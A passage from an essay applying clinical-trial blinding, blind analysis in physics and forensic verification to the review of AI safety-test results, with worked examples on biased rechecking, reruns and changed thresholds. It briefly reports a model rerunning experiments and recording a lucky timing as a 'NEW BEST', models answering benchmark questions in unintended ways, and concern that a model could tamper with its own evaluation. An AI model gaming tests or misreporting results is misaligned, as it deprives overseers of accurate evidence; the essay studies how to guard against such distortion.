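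Studies that compare trials with blinded assessors to trials without them tend to find no effect of blinding. Moustgaard (2020) reported a ratio of 1.01 for outcomes that depended on an observer's judgement. These comparisons are weaker evidence because trials that blind their assessors may also differ in size, funding or general quality, and those differences could hide a bias. Comparing blinded and unblinded assessments of the same patient avoids that problem. *Compelling evidence from meta epidemiological studies*, a review of research on trial methods, reported a ratio of 0.69 and found high-certainty evidence that unblinded assessors exaggerate subjective outcomes.

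One of the null results deserves more weight here because it concerns side effects, the part of a drug trial most like a safety test. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found a ratio of 1.00 for trials with unblinded assessors, and 1.01 when the harm was a matter of judgement. Despite the usual weakness of comparisons between trials, this result is a good reason not to assume that a bias measured on healing wounds applies in full to harms.

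In the same analysis, when the researchers left out studies that had recorded no harms, drugs looked less harmful in trials whose doctors and nurses knew which treatment patients were getting than in trials whose staff did not (a ratio of 0.68). One possible explanation is that staff who know the treatment are less likely to record a complaint as a side effect, so some complaints never reach an assessor.

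### Committees that changed almost nothing

Committees that don't know which treatment patients received rarely overturn a trial's result, though they should do so often if unblinded assessors are biased. Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues (2016) pooled 47 trials with 275,078 patients in *Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment*, a review for the medical research network Cochrane. They compared results based on hospital staff's verdicts with results based on the committees' verdicts. The ratio of the two results averaged 1.00, with a confidence interval from 0.97 to 1.04.

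The average conceals a difference between three kinds of trial.

| Hospital assessors | Trials | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Did not know the treatment | 35 | 1.00 (0.96 to 1.04) |
| Knew the treatment, but did not choose which events the committee saw | 2 | 0.76 (0.48 to 1.12) |
| Knew the treatment and chose which events the committee saw | 10 | 1.11 (0.96 to 1.27) |

The three ratios differed more than chance would usually produce (P = 0.03). However, both intervals for trials with unblinded staff include 1, and one of those rows contains only two trials, so the pattern in the table is tentative.

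Research on stroke trials has found the same overall result. In *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (2022), Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery describe their earlier analysis of 15 trials, 14 of which counted strokes or a set of events that included strokes. Pooling those 14 gave a ratio of 1.02 (0.95 to 1.10) between the two sets of results. No stroke trial in their review would have reached a different conclusion without its committee. Hospital staff knew the treatment in six of the 15 trials, and that made no detectable difference. The analysis lacked data from another 74 trials that might have qualified.

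The POINT trial shows how a review committee can overturn many verdicts without changing the result. It tested the blood thinner clopidogrel in 4,881 people soon after a minor stroke or a brief warning attack, and neither the patients nor the hospitals knew who was taking it. Farrant, Easton and colleagues (2019) report in *Assessment of the End Point Adjudication Process on the Results* that the committee cut the number of patients with a major event from 129 to 121 in the clopidogrel group and from 170 to 160 in the placebo group. Both counts fell by about 6%, so the hazard ratio, which compares how quickly events occur in the two groups, barely changed. It was 0.76 by the hospitals' count and 0.75 by the committee's.

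MR CLEAN, a Dutch trial of a procedure to remove blood clots after a stroke, was a harder test because patients knew whether they had had the procedure. A research nurse telephoned all 500 of them, or someone close to them, and scored their disability. Nobody had told her who had had the procedure, but a patient could easily mention it. A blinded committee then reviewed her scores, working from her written reports. *Added Value of a Blinded Outcome Adjudication Committee* (van der Ende, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2021) reports that the committee changed 53 of the scores (10.6%). The nurse had erred almost equally often in the two groups, and the procedure's estimated benefit was similar with either set of scores (an odds ratio of 1.60 by hers and 1.67 by the committee's). But because the committee relied on her reports, it could not have corrected a bias in what she chose to write down.

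### How both findings can be true

Hróbjartsson worked on both bodies of research, but they made different comparisons. One compared assessors who knew which treatment a patient had received with assessors who did not. The other, the Cochrane review, compared hospital staff with a distant committee. In 35 of its 47 trials, neither the staff nor the committee knew the treatment, so there was no bias from that knowledge for the committee to remove.

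The two sets of trials were also largely separate. Hróbjartsson and colleagues excluded trials with endpoint committees because a committee often knows the hospital's assessment or sees only the events that the hospital reported. If an unblinded doctor decides that a patient's dizzy spell was insignificant, the committee may never review it.

The outcomes also differed, and unblinded staff have less influence where the evidence is clear. A brain scan, for example, leaves less room for opinion than a half-healed wound. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (2023) found that local doctors and central reviewers differed slightly about when a cancer had progressed, but found no such difference about whether tumours had responded to treatment. In the 21 trials of Hróbjartsson and colleagues, the bias looked larger for clearly subjective outcomes (a ratio of 0.55) than for moderately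 subjective ones (0.93), but the difference was not statistically significant.

Blinded assessors still make mistakes, but they have no reason to make more of them in one group. Kahan and colleagues give a formula for how such even-handed errors affect a comparison:

measured difference = true difference × (1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate)

The false-positive rate is the share of non-events that assessors count as events, and the false-negative rate is the share of events that they miss. Suppose the true difference between two groups is 20 percentage points and the error rates are the same in both groups. If both rates are 5%, the trial will measure a difference of 18 points on average, and if both are 15%, it will measure 14. Such errors make a real difference look smaller and harder to detect, but on average they can't create a false one.

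Errors that favour one group are far more damaging than errors spread evenly over both. Godolphin and colleagues describe simulations based on five stroke trials, in which misjudging 2% to 6% of patients in one treatment's favour changed the trial's result. They also give the example of a trial of 5,000 patients in which a fifth have a stroke and the treatment prevents 18% of strokes. If the errors were spread evenly, assessors would have to misclassify about 65% of the strokes before the trial missed the benefit.

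### When a committee is not worth its cost

In nine stroke trials, Godolphin and colleagues estimated that committees cost an average of about £2,300 for each verdict they changed, and more than £100,000 in total in two of the trials. They concluded that a committee matters most when the hospital's assessors know the treatment, and may be unnecessary when they don't. A committee also matters more for subjective questions. In the ENOS trial, hospital staff and the committee agreed in only 54% of cases on how likely it was that the treatment had caused a serious adverse event.

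By the same reasoning, an expert panel would help an AI developer most when the first reviewers know which model they are judging and the policy leaves room for opinion. If the first reviewers judge ambiguous answers but can't tell which model wrote them, a panel would mainly correct random errors, and the money might be better spent on a larger test or a clearer policy. A panel would add nothing if the test counts how often a model runs a forbidden command and a log records every command.

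But the trials suggest that the main protection comes from reviewers not knowing which treatment a patient received, and a developer can blind reviewers in a similar way without a committee. Removing a model's name from a transcript is much cheaper than convening a panel of neurologists. Hospitals have to gather records, translate them and remove every mention of the drug, whereas the transcript of a safety test is complete as soon as the test ends.

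Committees may have benefits that these comparisons miss. Godolphin and colleagues suggest that hospital staff may take more care when they know someone will check their work, and that a committee can identify assessors who need more training. If knowing this does make staff more careful, their verdicts will be closer to the committee's, and the comparisons will understate the committee's value.

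### Two models in one queue

The equivalent design for a safety test puts the flags from the candidate model and its predecessor into one queue, in random order and without labels showing which model each flag came from. Suppose each model answers the same 1,000 prompts. The grader raises 40 flags on the predecessor and 60 on the candidate, and 80% of each model's flags are real failures. The table shows what happens if reviewers dismiss every false alarm and, in some cases, some real failures too.

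| Flags dismissed | Predecessor's confirmed failures | Candidate's confirmed failures | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% for both models (all correct) | 32 | 48 | 16 |
| 20% for the predecessor, 40% for the candidate | 32 | 36 | 4 |
| 40% for both models | 24 | 36 | 12 |

In the second row, reviewers have wrongly dismissed 12 of the candidate's real failures. Although they got 88 of the 100 verdicts right, the measured regression is three-quarters smaller. A manager who saw 32 failures for one model and 36 for the other would probably call them equally safe.

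This amount of bias is plausible by the standards of clinical trials. The true odds ratio between the two models is 1.53, and the biased review lowers it to 1.13. Dividing 1.13 by 1.53 gives 0.74, which is slightly milder than the average of 0.71 for unblinded assessors. Nobody has measured this ratio for safety reviewers, so their bias could be weaker or stronger.

In the third row, the reviewers are just as strict about the candidate, but they can't tell the models apart, so they treat the predecessor the same way. The difference shrinks from 16 to 12, as Kahan's formula predicts when reviewers miss a quarter of real failures. The regression remains visible because the candidate still has 1.5 times as many failures as its predecessor.

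In such a review, someone outside the review team would give each transcript a random number, shuffle the transcripts and keep the list that links numbers to models. The reviewers would apply one version of the policy to every transcript. Nobody would look at the list until every verdict was final, because a reviewer who learned the result halfway through could adjust the remaining verdicts.

The developer should have the predecessor's flags reviewed again, even if it already has verdicts from that model's release, because the earlier reviewers also had a launch waiting. If they dismissed 40% of the flags, they would have recorded 24 failures instead of 32. A careful review of the candidate would then make failures appear to rise from 24 to 48, rather than from 32 to 48. The policy may also have changed since the earlier review. In this example, a fresh review requires 40 extra verdicts.

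An unlabelled queue also helps to show whether reviewers are biased when they dismiss more of the candidate's flags. They may be right to do so, because the grader may misread one of the candidate's habits, such as following a refusal with harmless detail. If reviewers know which model is which, this explanation is hard to distinguish from bias. If they don't know and still dismiss 40% of the candidate's flags and 20% of the predecessor's, the explanation becomes much more credible.

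The design protects the comparison between the two models, but not the total number of failures confirmed for each. If the release gate allows 40 failures, a candidate with 48 real failures should be stopped. But if reviewers are too strict about what counts as a failure in both models, and confirm only 36 of the candidate's, it will pass. Reviewers can do this without recognising the candidate's flags, as long as they know that a release depends on the queue and that fewer confirmed failures would help.

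Hiding the labels also doesn't make a small test more informative. If a candidate model fails on 48 of 1,000 prompts and its predecessor fails on 32, the difference is 16 failures, and two equally safe models would differ by at least that much about one time in 15. Comparing the models prompt by prompt can give a developer stronger evidence. If both models failed on the same 20 prompts, the candidate failed alone on 28 and the predecessor failed alone on 12. Chance would produce a split that uneven only about one time in 60. Most drug trials can't make this comparison because each patient receives only one of the treatments.

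### Where a model is not like a patient

Trials assign patients to treatments at random, so that the groups are alike apart from the treatment. Safety tests have no equivalent step. This hardly matters when the candidate model and its predecessor are tested on the same fixed list of prompts. But in some tests, people or programs keep changing their prompts until the model fails. If they spend two weeks on the candidate and one on the predecessor, a rise in failures may only reflect the extra week. The developer could assign each tester a model at random, give all testers equal time, and not tell them which model they have.

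Even a fixed list is unfair if the developer trained the candidate on prompts that the predecessor failed. The candidate will then do better on those prompts than on similar ones it wasn't trained on, and reviewers working without labels can't detect this. The developer would need new prompts that neither model has trained on.

Reviewers may also recognize a model by its style. Trials have the same problem, including a Danish study of faster tests for heart attacks. The study's published plan, *A multicentre, randomized, controlled open-label trial to compare an Accelerated Rule-Out protocol*, describes its committee as blinded under the trial's rules, but states that members could in most cases work out a patient's group from the medical record.

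Van der Ende and colleagues recommend testing whether blinding has worked by asking assessors to guess the treatment, although MR CLEAN did not do this. In a safety review, guesses about the model can mislead, because a reviewer who thinks new models are safer may attribute every bad answer to the older one. If the older model really is worse, those guesses will often be right even if the reviewer can't recognise its style. Asking reviewers to also guess which model wrote some harmless answers would show whether they recognise the style. If they do, the developer could use reviewers who have never worked with either model.

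Finally, a trial generally uses the same definition of a stroke for both groups, but developers often revise their tests between releases by replacing prompts, rewording the scoring rules and upgrading the grader. Suppose the predecessor had 40 flags under last year's grader, but this year's more sensitive grader would raise 55 on the same answers. If this year's grader raises 60 flags for the candidate, the real increase is 5, not 20. A more lenient grader can also hide a real regression. Reviewers who see only the flags can't correct for either change.

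The remedy is to run the predecessor again on the current test, with the same grader and settings, before mixing the flags. Retesting a model is easier than retesting a patient, as long as the developer has kept a working copy.

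## Rechecking only the unwelcome results

Even when a developer tests two models in the same way and hides their names, somebody has to decide which results to recheck, and they usually choose the bad ones. A failed safety test holds up a launch, so engineers ask whether the prompt was fair, whether the grader misread the model's answer and whether the software crashed. Nobody has an urgent reason to ask the same about a pass. These questions are sensible, and engineers may answer them all honestly, but if they ask them only about failures, any result they change will go from a fail to a pass.

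Suppose a candidate model gives 1,000 answers, 40 of which are unsafe. The grader flags 30 of those, misses the other 10, and wrongly flags 10 safe answers.

| What reviewers recheck | False alarms removed | Missed failures found | Failures recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| The 40 flags | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| All 1,000 answers | 10 | 10 | 40 |

The reviewers in the second row make no mistakes and correct ten verdicts, but the total ends up a quarter too low. It was accurate before the review because the grader's two kinds of error happened to cancel out, but the reviewers removed only one kind.

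With other graders, rechecking only the flags can improve the total. Before the recheck, the total is wrong by the difference between the false alarms and the misses. A perfect recheck removes the false alarms, which leaves the total too low by the number of misses. This improves the total only if there are more than twice as many false alarms as misses. The grader in *SARSteer* raised 43 false alarms and missed 3 failures, so a perfect recheck would turn an overcount of 40 into an undercount of 3. The grader in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* raised about 10 false alarms and missed 26 failures, so the same recheck would increase the undercount from about 16 to 26. A developer that has never checked its grader's passes can't know whether rechecking only the flags would make its total more accurate.

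All of this can happen even with an unbiased reviewer. Before the review begins, motivated reasoning can already make an unwelcome result look more suspicious than a welcome one.

### Sixteen answers about Claude Opus 4.6

The best-documented example from an AI company involves a staff survey. Anthropic's safety policy required extra precautions for any model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, the model scored so well on most automated tests of this ability that those tests could no longer help rule out the ability. Anthropic therefore relied mainly on the opinions of 16 technical staff.

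The survey asked whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that connects a model to its tools and manages its work). Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job. The other five answers were unwelcome because they suggested the model might have crossed the threshold.

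Several of those five had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. Some, for example, doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five to clarify their views. It reports that each had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or thought the model less capable on reflection. The system card gives the final result as 0 out of 16.

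Inconsistent answers are a good reason to go back to someone, but the eleven people who answered no could also have misunderstood the question, perhaps by picturing a more senior researcher. Staff estimated that the model had raised their productivity by 30% to 700%, and several thought it had enough "raw power" for entry-level work. Anthropic doesn't describe looking for people whose no seemed at odds with their other answers. Because it contacted only the five who answered yes, the number of yeses could fall but not rise.

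People also change their minds about hard questions, and only the five who had answered yes were given a chance to. If a second conversation changed one answer in five, in either direction, contacting the five would leave four yeses on average, while contacting all sixteen would leave about six. In the real follow-up, far more than one answer in five changed, which suggests that the question had confused people. This makes it more important to know whether the other eleven were confused too.

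This survey was about capability, so no automated grader had flagged anything and there was no transcript to reread, but the mechanism is the same as in a safety test. Some of the first results are wrong, the company rechecks only the unwelcome ones, and the corrections all favor the result it wanted.

Less may have depended on the count of 0 out of 16 than it seems. Anthropic had not decided beforehand how many yeses would matter, and said it would expect many, across most kinds of work, if a model had really crossed the threshold. It also called its case for ruling out that the threshold had been crossed "more tenuous than for any previous model". It already had the required security in place, and it chose to write the sabotage risk report that its policy would have required above the threshold.

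### METR's review of the survey

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published later that month, cited the survey as evidence that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. It pointed readers to the system card but did not mention the follow-up.

METR, which had access to the survey questions and to summaries of the follow-up conversations, found that this was inaccurate. When announcing its review in May, METR (2026) said that Anthropic had counted a missing response as a negative one. One of the five people had never directly given an answer that put the model below the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". That may be true, but it would not mean the person had answered no to the survey question. METR suggested reporting one participant without a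 direct answer and fifteen who put the chance below 50% after the follow-up. It dropped the objection from an updated version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct the wording.

The updated version, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), rates the selective follow-up as a minor issue. METR thought that staff might feel more pressure to imply low risk in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to expect that Anthropic had put strong pressure on these five, although it had seen only the summaries. But because only the unwelcome answers were rechecked, the follow-up could shift the result in only one direction, even if every conversation had been neutral.

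METR was more troubled by the answer options. The lowest answer to the main question was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who saw a 1% chance and one who saw a 45% chance would have ticked the same box. Even if all sixteen had clearly answered no, the risk could still have fallen anywhere in a wide range. METR recommended adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. Its own trials of AI's effect on programmers' productivity also made it doubt that staff could judge such questions accurately.

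The survey's wording leaned in the same direction. Its title named the safety level that the answers would help to rule in or out, and the heading above the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR thought this might anchor people towards understating what the model could do, and rated it another minor issue. METR also noticed that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffolding, while the Risk Report left out "modest", which made the "no" answers sound slightly stronger.

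METR still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. It based this on other evidence, including its own tests of the model and several months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field. With only the evidence in the original Risk Report, METR would probably have disagreed. The conclusion seems to have been right, but the survey supported it much less than a score of 0 out of 16 suggests.

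In April 2026 Anthropic reported a similar survey of 18 staff about a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. One person thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so with three months of work on its scaffolding. This time Anthropic published the answers without following up with any respondents, and added that it suspected the numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had before.

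Publishing the first answers is an improvement, because readers can judge them for themselves. The comment beside them is harder to justify. The earlier numbers fell after conversations with only the people who had said yes. Those conversations could lower the count but not raise it, so the drop doesn't show what would happen if Anthropic talked to everyone. Readers comparing the two final results would also see a jump from 0 of 16 to 5 of 18, although the first answers had barely changed (5 of 16 and 5 of 18).

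### Running a failed test again

A developer can also recheck a failure by giving the model the same prompt again. A model's output is usually partly random, so the same prompt may produce an unsafe answer on one run and a safe answer on the next. If each run fails independently with probability *f*, the chance of at least one pass in *n* runs is 1 − *f*ⁿ.

| Chance of failing one run | Passes at least once in 1 run | In 3 runs | In 5 runs |
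|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 41% |
| 70% | 30% | 66% | 83% |
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% |

If an engineer may run a test up to three times and keep the first pass, a model that fails 70% of the time will pass about two times in three. Each rerun may seem reasonable by itself, because the engineer can sincerely wonder whether a strange failure was a fluke. But passes can be flukes too, and nobody reruns them to check.

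The same thing can happen to a whole test. Suppose a release gate allows 20 failures in 1,000 answers, and the candidate model has a 2.4% chance of failing on each prompt. It should fail about 24 times on average, but it has roughly a 24% chance of passing in a single run. If the developer runs the test up to three times and keeps the best result, the chance of passing rises to about 56%. The effect would be smaller if the same few prompts caused most of the failures every time, because the results would vary less between runs.

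Reporting the best of many runs can be a precaution when a high score is the worrying result. Anthropic often did this when it tested Opus 4.6 for dangerous abilities, running each automated research test 30 times and usually reporting the highest score. The best run shows what the model might do for a determined user. In a test of harmful behaviour, the worrying result is a failure, so the equivalent precaution is to report the worst run, or to count a prompt as failed if any run fails.

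AI models that run experiments can also repeat them until they get a good result. Anthropic describes a user who asked Mythos Preview to make a piece of code run faster. After finishing the real work, the model ran about 160 more experiments, mostly with unchanged code. It wrote in its notes that the stable median time was about 7.58 microseconds, but it recorded a lucky 7.473 as a "NEW BEST". A developer that lets models manage its safety tests would need to give them the same rules about reruns as its engineers.

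Those rules should exist before the test begins. The developer could set the number of runs per prompt, report the share that failed, and allow extra runs only after a fault that the software logs automatically, such as a crash or a lost connection. Every such fault would have to trigger a rerun, whatever the score. Records of every run, including the discarded ones, would let someone else check that the developer followed the rules.

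Running each prompt five times takes five times as much computing time as running it once. Engineers will also eventually meet a fault that nobody listed, and a strict rule would make them keep a result they know is wrong. They could instead rerun the whole affected batch, including the passes, and publish both sets of results with an explanation.

### Changing the test after seeing the score

Engineers who read a batch of failures often find a real defect in the grader. For example, it may flag refusals that end with harmless advice. Fixing the defect can still distort the comparison with the predecessor.

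In the earlier example of two models in one queue, the grader raised 60 flags on the candidate, 12 of them false, and 40 on the predecessor, 8 of them false. The candidate therefore had 48 real failures and the predecessor had 32, a regression of 16.

| Repaired grader used on | Candidate | Predecessor | Apparent regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| Candidate only | 48 | 40 | 8 |
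| Both models | 48 | 32 | 16 |

A repair that removes only false alarms makes the candidate's count more accurate. But if the developer keeps the predecessor's old score, the apparent regression drops to 8, half the real one. As with any other change to a test, the developer should rescore both models with the repaired test. This takes little work if the developer has kept the predecessor's answers for the grader to score again.

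Anthropic found that the software in its tests of Mythos Preview had been limiting how much text some models could work with at once. It then reran the tests for the earlier Opus 4.6, updated that model's scores, and reported that the changes did not affect its previous decisions.

Even if engineers apply a grader repair to both models, their search for faults can still be unfair. If they read only the candidate's failures, they will mostly find false alarms caused by its style. The repair will then fix those errors but leave the ones caused by the predecessor's style. Engineers should look for faults in a mix of both models' answers, including answers that the grader passed.

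Launch pressure makes a lopsided search for faults more likely. In the Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic disclosed that it had used the model to debug the tests, analyse results and fix problems "under time pressure". Anthropic was concerned that an untrustworthy model could tamper with its own evaluation. But hurried people are also likely to start with the test faults that are holding up a release, and may never reach the ones that made a score look too good.

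Anthropic has looked for some of those as well. After publishing the system card, it ran an improved detector for cheating on BrowseComp, a test in which models search the web for obscure facts. The detector found three more questions that Opus 4.6 had answered in an unintended way. Anthropic marked them wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%.

In a version of the test that used several copies of the model, the detector found eleven such answers. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the questions. The model got eight right, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Marking all eleven wrong would have lowered it by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. Either method is defensible, so a developer should choose between them before it knows how each would affect the score.

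Developers can also change a test's pass mark. In a trial for the same system card, biology experts used Opus 4.6 to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus, and graders counted the critical errors in their plans. Few errors would suggest a dangerous model. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 errors out of 18 as an important warning sign. It lowered that threshold to 1.8 after further analysis and expert advice, because it thought the new figure better reflected how hard it is to turn a plan into laboratory work.

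Anthropic doesn't state whether it made the change before or after seeing the results. The change made no difference this time, because the plans averaged 6.6 critical errors, well above both limits. But a later model whose users averaged three errors would have triggered the old warning and not the new one. When a developer changes a limit, it can report the result under both the old and new limits for at least one release. This takes almost no extra work and shows whether the change affected the outcome.

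### Looking for the failures that nobody reported

Clinical trials have a version of this problem that even a perfect review committee can't solve, because the committee often sees only the events that hospital staff report. Suppose the treatment does nothing, and 100 patients in each group have a stroke. Staff who know which patients got the treatment report 95 strokes in the control group but only 80 in the treated group, perhaps because they attribute more of the treated patients' milder strokes to other causes. If the committee confirms every reported stroke, the treatment will seem to prevent about 16% of strokes.

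A trial can also search for missed events. Its central office might check every patient's scans, blood tests and hospital admissions for signs of a stroke, and send anything suspicious to the committee whether or not the hospital reported it. The search has to be equally thorough in both groups. It is expensive because most of the extra files the committee reviews will contain no event.

Without such a search, agreement between a committee and hospital staff is less reassuring. If the staff in the Cochrane review's trials had overlooked events in one group, those events could have been missing from both sets of results, and comparing the two would not have revealed the omission.

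An AI developer can do the equivalent of searching patients' records by rechecking answers that the grader passed. The simplest fair rule is to recheck passes and flags at the same rate. In the example of 1,000 answers at the start of this section, reviewers who rechecked a random quarter of each group would read 10 flags and 240 passes. On average they would remove 2.5 false alarms and find 2.5 missed failures, so the failure count would stay at 40. If the grader's errors didn't cancel out, the same rule would on average remove a quarter of the error in the count, whether the count was too high or too low.

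The drawback is that most of the work goes into reading safe answers. At two minutes each, the 240 passes would take eight hours and probably turn up two or three failures. A developer could instead recheck all 40 flags and a tenth of the passes, and count each missed failure found in that sample as ten, because only a tenth of the passes were read. That takes fewer reviews, but the result is much less certain. A sample of 96 passes would contain none of the ten missed failures about one time in three. If it contained two, the estimated total would be 50, and someone would have to defend delaying a launch over failures that no one had seen. Sampling more heavily from answers that the grader narrowly passed would help, as long as the developer adjusted for the different sampling rates.

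Small surveys don't have this problem. Anthropic could have avoided choosing whom to contact by talking to the other eleven people as well.

### Settling the analysis before seeing the result

Physicists have dealt with one-sided checking for decades. A team will keep looking for mistakes if it measures a surprising value, but is tempted to stop and publish if the value matches the accepted one. In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman (2005) thought there was at least circumstantial evidence that this had biased past measurements. They describe how physicists now hide the answer from themselves until they have finished checking.

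One way to keep a team from rechecking only the unwelcome results is to have a computer add a secret number to the result. The team can still test its equipment, fix its software and estimate its errors, but it can't tell whether a correction brings the answer closer to the one it expects. When everyone agrees that the analysis is finished, the computer removes the number. In a search for a rare particle, a team may instead hide the part of the data where the particle would appear until it has settled the rules for what counts as a detection. *Blind analysis* (MacCoun and Perlmutter, 2015) argued that other sciences should adopt such methods too.

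An AI developer could apply the idea to all the decisions that people now make after seeing a score. Someone outside the test team would withhold the totals and model names. The team would examine a mixed batch of flagged and passed answers, remove faulty prompts, repair the grader and decide which technical faults justify a rerun. It would finalize those decisions before anyone calculated the scores.

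Hiding everything from the team would be risky, because a broken test can look like a good result. If the grader crashed and returned empty labels for half the answers, the failure count would drop. The team should see how many answers the software completed and how many labels came back empty, but not how many answers failed. Some failures also need to be reported at once, such as working instructions for a weapon, and a rule written in advance should allow reviewers to do so.

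The method also slows people down when they are most impatient, and the team can't anticipate every fault. If the team finds a genuine error after seeing the scores, it should correct the error, publish the old and new totals side by side, and check whether the error also turned any failures into passes.

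## Blind second opinions and planted test cases

A wrong dismissal is hard to notice because the reviewer closes the flag, the failure count stays low, and nobody has a reason to read the transcript again. A developer can find these mistakes in two main ways. One is blind verification, in which a second person judges the same flag without knowing the first verdict. The other is to plant cases with known answers among the real ones and count how many the reviewers get wrong. Forensic laboratories have tried both, and the best records come from firearms examiners, who compare the marks on bullets and cartridge cases to decide whether they came from the same gun.

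### Second examiners who know the first answer

Firearms laboratories commonly have a second examiner check the first one's conclusions, and the second examiner can often see them. Mattijssen and colleagues (2020) compared this arrangement with blind checking in Dutch casework. According to a summary by the North Carolina Office of Indigent Defense Services, the two examiners disagreed about the strength of the evidence in 42.3% of conclusions when the second was blind and 12.5% when the second was not.

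If the two sets of cases were similar, in roughly 30% of cases an examiner who could see the first answer endorsed a conclusion they would not have reached alone. Some of these differences may have been small, because the examiners were judging how strong the evidence was as well as whether the marks matched.

The study's higher rate of disagreement shows that the blind examiners were thinking for themselves, but not that blind checking made the results more accurate. The cases were real crimes, so nobody knew the right answers, and a second examiner who flipped a coin would also often disagree with the first. Independent judgment still matters because a second examiner's agreement is evidence only if they could realistically have disagreed.

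Mattijssen and colleagues also found that the odds of an examiner's proposed conclusion becoming the laboratory's final one were about 2.5 times as high for higher-status examiners as for lower-status ones. Higher-status examiners may be right more often, but the correct answers weren't known, so the difference could reflect skill, deference or both.

### Two errors that passed every check

In 2004, the FBI wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, to the Madrid bombings. One FBI examiner matched his fingerprint to one from Madrid, and two more agreed, knowing that a colleague had already declared a match. An expert appointed by the court also agreed. Spanish police, working separately, had told the FBI that their comparison was negative, and they later matched the print to an Algerian man. By then Mayfield had spent two weeks in custody. The two men's prints were unusually similar,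 so a blind examiner might have made the same mistake, but the agreement of four experts looked like much stronger evidence than it was.

A similar error in Rhode Island is more instructive, because the laboratory's rules already required blind verification. In 2021 an examiner at the state crime laboratory matched 13 cartridge cases from a murder investigation to a Glock pistol, and a second examiner agreed. The first examiner could not testify, so in 2024 the second examined the evidence again and a third verified the result. All three were wrong, as the cartridge cases matched a different Glock that police in Boston had. Shea (2024), in *Rhode Island State Crime Lab suspends firearms forensic testing pending review*, reported that about 50 active criminal cases were on hold as a result.

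The laboratory hired Ronald Nichols, a firearms consultant, to find out what had gone wrong. In *Report of Findings*, Nichols (2024) concluded that some of the marks were so different that they should have ruled out the first Glock immediately. He blamed a lack of diligence, probably compounded by confirmation bias. The verification form appears to have recorded both examiners' results on one sheet. The third examiner had also heard in conversation that the case was a match, and the second was re-examining a conclusion he had already approved.

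The psychologist Nicholas Scurich gave a simpler explanation in his Scientific American opinion piece, *Firearm Forensics Is Still Troubled by Systemic Failure*. He attributed part of the error to verification that was not blind. He is right about what happened, but the rule itself was sound. A shared spreadsheet with a column for each reviewer's verdict would make an AI developer's rule fail in the same way.

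An error discovered later at the same laboratory is closer to a wrongly dismissed flag. In a 2022 gun case, a fingerprint examiner failed to link a smudged print on a shotgun to the suspect. Ocean State Media's *With toolmark testing still outsourced, R.I. Crime Lab moves to rebuild staff* (2025) reports that a second examiner, who had access to the first examiner's conclusions, verified the result. A new database search before the trial found the match.

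### Whether an open check is worse than none

Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, call verification that is not blind "worse than ineffective". They argue that a second examiner who knows the first one's answer tends to repeat its errors, and that everyone else then believes two people reached the same conclusion independently. They give the example of an examiner who wrongly matched bullets in a 2023 proficiency test. A colleague who knew his answers checked them and agreed without further discussion.

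The Rhode Island case shows how false corroboration can cause harm. In April 2022 a national ballistics database linked the cartridge cases to the correct Glock. Such leads go to police investigators, who decide whether to ask for a laboratory comparison. Nichols found it understandable that nobody had followed up on this lead, since the laboratory had already confirmed a match to a different gun.

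Still, the argument depends on people mistaking an open check for an independent one. Examiners in the Dutch study who knew the first answer still disagreed with one conclusion in eight, so open checking is not always a formality. A second reader who sees the first one's notes can also notice a misquoted policy or a skipped paragraph. If nobody counts that reader's agreement as a second opinion, the check may help and should do little harm.

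Practitioners' objections to blind checking are mostly practical. Nichols, who defends firearms examination as a valid science, said verification is hard to keep blind in a laboratory with few staff. Since the error, Rhode Island has paid outside laboratories about $58,000 for final checks, and its director wants to send out only a random 5% of cases. "It's very difficult to ship a gun through FedEx," he told reporters. AFTE, the firearms examiners' professional association, investigated the 2023 test and found that examiners had let expectations influence them, misunderstood their laboratories' policies or misjudged how similar the marks were. Scurich and Albright accept these findings but think AFTE gave too little attention to the test's design and to verification.

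They also acknowledge that nobody has shown how well blind verification works, and they want more research on it. A developer should therefore adopt it as a sensible precaution and measure whether it helps. It is much easier with transcripts than with guns, because a developer can instantly send an exact copy to someone in another building.

### Which flags get a second reader

In the earlier example of a release gate, a second person can read all 32 flags. At five minutes each, that takes less than three hours. A developer with thousands of flags has to choose which ones get a second reading. It could include every flag about severe harms, such as weapons, every flag the first reviewer judged with low confidence, and a random share of the rest.

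Although wrong dismissals are the main worry, the developer should also send second readers confirmed flags, chosen by the same rules as the dismissed ones. If second readers received only dismissed flags, they would know the first verdict. Their corrections could also only raise the failure count, which is the opposite bias from one-sided checking that lowers it.

The random share of dismissals sent to a second reader should include those that seem too simple to need checking, such as one that rests on a known fault in the prompt. The Rhode Island laboratory made a similar exception for cartridge cases that plainly came from different types of gun. Such exceptions save time, but reviewers will learn which reasons let them avoid a second reader.

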